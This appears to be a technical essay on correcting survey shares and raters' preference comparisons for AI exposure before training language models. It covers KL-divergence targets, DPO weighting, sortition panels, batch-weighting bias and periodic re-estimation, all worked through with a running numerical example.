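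The main difficulty is that people choose friends who resemble them. A non-user whose friends all use AI may have thought like a user all along. Randomly giving some people in the network access to AI removes most of this problem, but people with many friends are still more likely to know someone with access. If half the network gets access, a person with one friend has a 50% chance of knowing a user, and a person with four has a 94% chance. Researchers therefore have to compare people with the same number of friends, or weight each person by their chance of exposure.

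Researchers can compare places with different AI adoption without controlling who uses it. In Eurostat's data, for example, use of generative AI is 30 points higher in Denmark than in Romania. If indirect influence worked as in the running example, AI would shift non-users' answers by 2.4 points more in Denmark than in Romania. But Danes and Romanians disagree about many things for other reasons, so two countries are far too few. Researchers would need dozens of regions, surveys from before and after AI use spread, and ideally a cause of the adoption differences that is unrelated to opinion, such as a staggered launch.

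They would also need to follow the same people over time, because the group of non-users changes as more people adopt AI. National media are again a problem, because they reach every region of a country at once.

Researchers could study search summaries separately, without these groupings. A browser extension could hide the summaries from a random half of a panel of non-users for several months. Both halves would then answer the same opinion questions. Volunteers would need to do most of their searching in a browser where the extension works, and the experiment would measure only one of the channels.

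A developer with an ordinary survey can't do any of this, but it can label its corrected figure as no-direct-use opinion and show how its estimate of no-AI opinion changes with the assumed size of indirect influence. In the running example, the 52% would become 51% if indirect influence had raised agreement by 1 point, 48% if it had raised agreement by 4 points, and 53% if it had lowered agreement by 1 point.

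## Training on the corrected distribution

A developer can apply a correction for AI exposure when training a model in two ways. With survey answers, the developer uses the corrected shares as the training target instead of the raw ones. With comparisons of AI responses, the developer weights each rater's choices in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. In the running example, a survey with too many AI users finds 64.8% agreement, and weighting by exposure lowers this to 57%. The correction has worked only if the trained model ends up closer to 57% than it would have without the correction.

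### Survey shares as the target

A language model answers a multiple-choice question by giving each option a probability. The usual loss for matching those probabilities to survey shares is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ P_corrected(y | x) × log[P_corrected(y | x) ÷ P_model(y | x)]

The sum runs over the answers y to a question x, and the developer averages it over all questions. The loss is zero when the model's probabilities equal the corrected shares. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used this loss to train four models on 3,229 questions from Pew's panel, with separate shares for 22 groups such as Southerners and Democrats. Jo's loss differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so the same probabilities minimize both. Suh and colleagues also trained directly on the distance that accounts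 for the order of the answers. The results were about equally close to the survey, but the divergence also works for unordered answers.

The correction enters only through P_corrected, so the rest of the training stays the same. But the loss has to use every answer's share. Some methods train a model only on the most popular answer, which is "agree" at both 64.8% and 57%, so the correction would have no effect. Another method copies each answer into the training data in proportion to its share. With 50 copies per question, 57% has to be rounded to 56% or 58%, and that 1-point error is as large as many corrections for AI's influence.

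### When a correction is too small to survive

The correction in the running example moves the target by 7.8 points. As a divergence, that is

0.57 × log(0.57 ÷ 0.648) + 0.43 × log(0.43 ÷ 0.352) ≈ 0.013 nats

A model that predicted 67% when the target was 57% would have a loss of about 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The correction is smaller than this 10-point error, and errors of that size are common.

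After training, the models of Suh and colleagues were 0.094 to 0.121 away from human answers on new questions. Random differences between samples of people would account for only about 0.03. Jo's model did only slightly better on the questions it had trained on (0.12) than on new ones (0.13). Skobelev, Fithian and Han (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026) trained four small models on individual answers to three long-running surveys. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, 2025) used a regression to adjust the shares the models stated, without retraining the models. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Demographic Pluralism*, 2026) tested a fine-tuning method by Cao and colleagues on questions from many countries.

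| Results from | Measure | Error left | Running example's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Distance along the answer scale | 0.094–0.121 | 0.078 |
| Jo | Distance along the answer scale | 0.13 | 0.078 |
| Kambhatla and colleagues | Distance along the answer scale | About 0.15 | 0.078 |
| Skobelev and colleagues | Share of answers in the wrong place | 0.187–0.282 | 0.078 |
| Wu and colleagues (Cao's method) | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.217–0.539 | Under 0.07 |

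The comparison is rough, because most of the questions have more than two answers. Skobelev and colleagues' figures also include a lot of sampling noise, because they compare the model with small groups, some of only five people. Even so, every method leaves an error larger than the correction. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested two fine-tuned models on 22 questions. One model's answers differed detectably from people's on 21 questions, and the other's did on all 22.

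A correction can still be worth making when it is smaller than the error. If a model typically misses its target by 10 points, and the misses are unrelated to the correction, its typical error against the true 57% is

without the correction: √(10² + 7.8²) ≈ 12.7 points

with the correction: 10 points

Removing a 1-point effect of direct use amounts to a half-point correction. For a correction of that size, the same calculation gives a miss of 10.01 points without it and 10 with it, a difference too small to notice on a single question. A correction that shifts many questions in the same direction can show up in their average. But with misses of 10 points, it would take about 1,500 questions to detect a half-point shift, compared with about seven for a 7.8-point shift.

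The direct test is to train two copies of a model with identical settings, one on the raw shares and one on the corrected shares, and compare their answers. The usual checks are less sensitive. Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by how often two answers to the same question match, and call a model calibrated when its answers match each other as often as people's do. After about 3,000 training examples, all their models had match rates within 10% of the human rate. But a model trained on the uncorrected 64.8% would also be within 10%, with a match rate 1.07 times the corrected one, and a model with the shares reversed, so that 43% agree instead of 57%, would score perfectly.

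A correction can also show up in a model's multiple-choice answers but not in its conversation. Jo asked a trained model eight open questions, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible change in its replies. The training did make the model worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Developers who want a model to reflect public opinion in conversation need to test its conversational replies.

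Alternatively, a developer could keep the corrected shares outside the model. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models to draw answers in the proportions given in the prompt, which removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on new prompts of the kinds used in training. The developer could then put "57% agree" in the prompt and change the number whenever the estimate changes. This works only for questions that a survey has asked.

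### Weighting raters' comparisons

For comparisons of responses, the developer gives each rater a weight:

loss = Σ w_i × L_i ÷ Σ w_i

Here w_i is rater i's weight and L_i is the average loss over that rater's comparisons. Averaging first keeps raters who complete more comparisons from counting more. In the running example, each low-exposure person has a weight of 2.5 and each AI user 0.625, a ratio of four to one. If each AI user rated 80 pairs and each low-exposure person 20, summing the losses without averaging would exactly cancel the weights and return the training signal to 64.8%.

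Even with correct weights, ordinary preference training doesn't reproduce the raters' shares. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has this loss for a comparison in which the rater preferred A to B:

−log S(β × [gain of A − gain of B])

A response's gain is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made it. S turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A lower β lets the model move further from where it started. If 57% of the weighted raters prefer A, the loss is lowest when S(...) equals 0.57. This happens when β times the difference in gains is about 0.28. With a β of 0.1, a typical value, the difference is 2.8, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 17. A model that initially gave A 50% of the time would then give it about 94% of the time. If it were trained on the uncorrected figure of 64.8%, it would give A 99.8% of the time.

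The weights therefore change how strongly the model favours the majority's choice, but the minority's choice nearly disappears either way. Skobelev and colleagues note that this kind of gap can remain however much preference data a developer collects, because the gap comes from the training objective. A developer who wants to preserve the shares needs a method such as the one in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, with a target of 57% of the reward models favouring A.

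### One representative panel or all raters, weighted

The closest test of rater weights on alignment data is a 2026 study that used sortition, the kind of lottery that fills citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 PRISM raters matching US adults on seven characteristics. The researchers set quotas, used an algorithm to find panels that met them, and chose one at random, with odds that gave people from scarce groups the best possible chance of selection. They then trained Llama models with DPO. The "Hard Panel" model learned only from the 145 selected raters. The "Soft Panel" model learned from everyone, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery. Averaged over many panel draws, the Hard Panel loss equals the Soft Panel loss.

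The researchers judged the results using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Times training used each comparison (approximate) | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
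|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In direct comparisons, Hard Panel beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time and Soft Panel beat it 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

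Hard Panel did much better than Soft Panel, which is odd if their losses are the same on average. Repetition could explain the gap. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data repeated it more often, and the ranking of the four trained models follows the number of repetitions. The researchers partly checked for this by stopping the two small-data models early, when they had changed as much as the others. The ranking held, but Hard Panel still repeated its data about 12 times. A model trained on 145 raters chosen without quotas would have been a better control, but the researchers did not include one. Chance could also explain the gap, since the researchers drew only one panel and the intervals cover variation in the rankings but not in who was selected.

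The cleanest evidence for weighting is the small advantage of Soft Panel over the unweighted model, because both were trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so better quotas might have produced a larger gain. On the other hand, a single AI judge did all the ranking.

The February preprint concludes that representative panels bring models closer to the public's values. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the later version for the machine learning conference ICML, adds a second preference dataset, other panel sizes and other weighting methods, and more cautiously calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel would discard a lot of higher-quality data. That is likely when correcting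 for AI exposure, because a balanced panel has to leave out more AI users when low-exposure raters are scarce.

Because PRISM recorded how often raters used language models, a developer could add AI exposure to the seven characteristics. The population share should come from about the same date as the 2023 ratings. In August 2024, 67% of US adults had never used a chatbot, so a panel of 145 would need about 97 people who hadn't. If never-users were as common among all PRISM raters as among those who later returned (19.4%), about 270 would be available before applying the other quotas. Weighting all the raters instead of selecting a panel would keep more of the data. Never-users would each get a weight of about 3.5 and everyone else 0.4, giving an effective sample size of roughly 570. The developer should fit the exposure weights together with those for the other characteristics, because multiplying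 finished weights by an exposure weight would upset the balance of age and education.

### How training can undo the weights

Large weights cause a problem in training that doesn't arise in a survey estimate. Training processes data in small batches, and the sortition study divided each batch's loss by the total weight in that batch to keep the updates a similar size. This introduces a bias when raters are rare and heavily weighted. For example, if the 11 never-users among the 530 returning PRISM raters were weighted to make up half the total, half of all 32-comparison batches (about the size in the sortition study) would contain no never-users. AI users would have all the influence in those batches. Over the whole of training, never-users would have about 32% of the influence instead of 50%. With the running example's opinions, the model would learn from a figure of 61.7% instead of 57%.

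Dividing every batch by the same fixed number removes this bias. So does sampling comparisons in proportion to their weights and then treating them equally. Either way, the model still depends heavily on 11 people.

Capping the weights makes training steadier but, as with survey estimates, brings back some of the original error. Many developers, like Jo, also clip gradients, which limits how far one batch can change the model. A batch with a heavily weighted rater is the most likely to hit that limit, so clipping can reduce that rater's influence without the developer noticing. It is safer to recruit more low-exposure raters, or to choose a cap openly and publish each group's resulting share of influence.

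### Correcting twice

Survey organisations usually publish weights with their data, and Suh and colleagues used Pew's weights to calculate their target shares. A developer who adds exposure weights to the published ones can easily correct for the same imbalance twice.

Suppose 20% of a survey's raw sample is low-exposure, and the published weights for age and education raise that group's share to 35%. Low-exposure people make up half of the population, so their extra weight should be 50% ÷ 35%, or about 1.4. If the developer calculates it from the raw sample instead, the extra weight is 2.5. The low-exposure group then counts for 68% of the weighted total, and agreement falls to 52.2%. That is coincidentally close to the no-direct-use figure of 52%, so the developer could mistake the error for a successful causal correction.

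To avoid this, developers should apply the published weights before calculating each group's share of the sample. Pew's own panel may then need no further correction. Pew's estimate that 49% of adults use chatbots comes from that panel after weighting, so weighting the same survey to 49% would change nothing. Skobelev and colleagues trained on unweighted answers, so a correction could still have an effect there.

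A later training step can also reverse a correction. If a developer trains a model on corrected shares and then adjusts its answers with a regression like that of Kambhatla and colleagues, using uncorrected survey shares as examples, the adjustment will pull the answers back towards 64.8%. One to ten examples can be enough.

### Survey corrections and response ratings

If a developer measured the gap between AI users and low-exposure people in a survey and applied it to ratings of AI responses, the correction would probably fail. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to prompts about gender on five qualities. The differences between groups depended on the quality being rated. Men rated responses as less toxic than women did, but their helpfulness ratings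 did not detectably differ. Conservatives rated responses as more emotionally aware than liberals did, but not as more or less toxic.

Ali and colleagues didn't analyse AI exposure, but its effects are unlikely to be simpler than the ones they found. For example, regular users may have got used to a chatbot's tone, which would affect their ratings of its style but not their opinions about taxes. Developers therefore need to record AI exposure for the raters themselves and estimate the gap separately for each quality.

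Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating. Training on the majority rating would also erase most exposure corrections, just as training on the most popular survey answer does.

Reweighting responses can't recover preferences that the data never captured. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that the responses raters choose between are often too alike to show how much people's preferences differ. If people with little AI exposure would have preferred a much plainer answer but neither option was plain, giving their choices more weight won't train the model to produce one.

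### Several plausible targets

The corrected share is an estimate, and its uncertainty is easy to lose during training. Suppose a developer can't decide between 57% and 52% as the target and trains on both equally. Because the loss is an average over the target shares, this is the same as training on 54.5%. The model would match neither figure, and its answers would not reveal that the developer had been unsure.

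Developers can learn more by training a separate model on each target, or one model whose prompt names the target it should match, and seeing which answers depend on the choice of target. If that is too expensive, they can still evaluate a single model against several targets. A model that gives 58% agreement is better than one that gives 53% if the true figure is 57%, but worse if it is 52%. If one model comes closest to every plausible target, developers can choose it without deciding which target is right. The targets could include estimates based on different benchmarks for AI use or different assumptions about confounding, as well as the ends of any bounds narrow enough to be useful.

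For comparison data, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses the raters' choices to infer which mixtures of preferences they could have. A developer can then test against a range of possible populations even when nobody recorded who the raters were. The method can't show which raters use AI, so it can supplement a survey question about AI exposure but not replace it.

### When to estimate again

As AI use spreads, a developer who updates the population shares should also update the opinions, using data from the same survey date. In the running example, suppose 10 of every 100 people move from the low-exposure half to the AI users without changing their minds. Agreement is still 57%, but combining the new shares of 60% and 40% with the old agreement rates of 70% and 44% gives 59.6%. The new users kept their opinions when they changed groups, so the old averages may no longer fit the new groups.

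AI use has grown by more than 10 percentage points in well under a year, so a developer should probably measure exposure every few months and ask the same few opinion questions each time. Retraining can wait until the corrected distribution has changed. With two surveys that each have an effective sample size of 640, a change of less than about 5 points could be due to chance, though surveying the same people both times would detect smaller changes.

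Developers can sometimes add new raters without starting over. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that learns a few shared reward functions and represents each rater as a mixture of them. When people join, the system keeps the shared functions fixed and learns only the newcomers' mixtures. A developer could add low-exposure raters this way as they become scarcer. But the system then has its simulated raters vote to choose one response, so small changes in the makeup of the rater pool often won't change the winner.

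An estimate of the chatbot's influence can also become outdated when a new version is released, so surveys should record which version respondents have been using.
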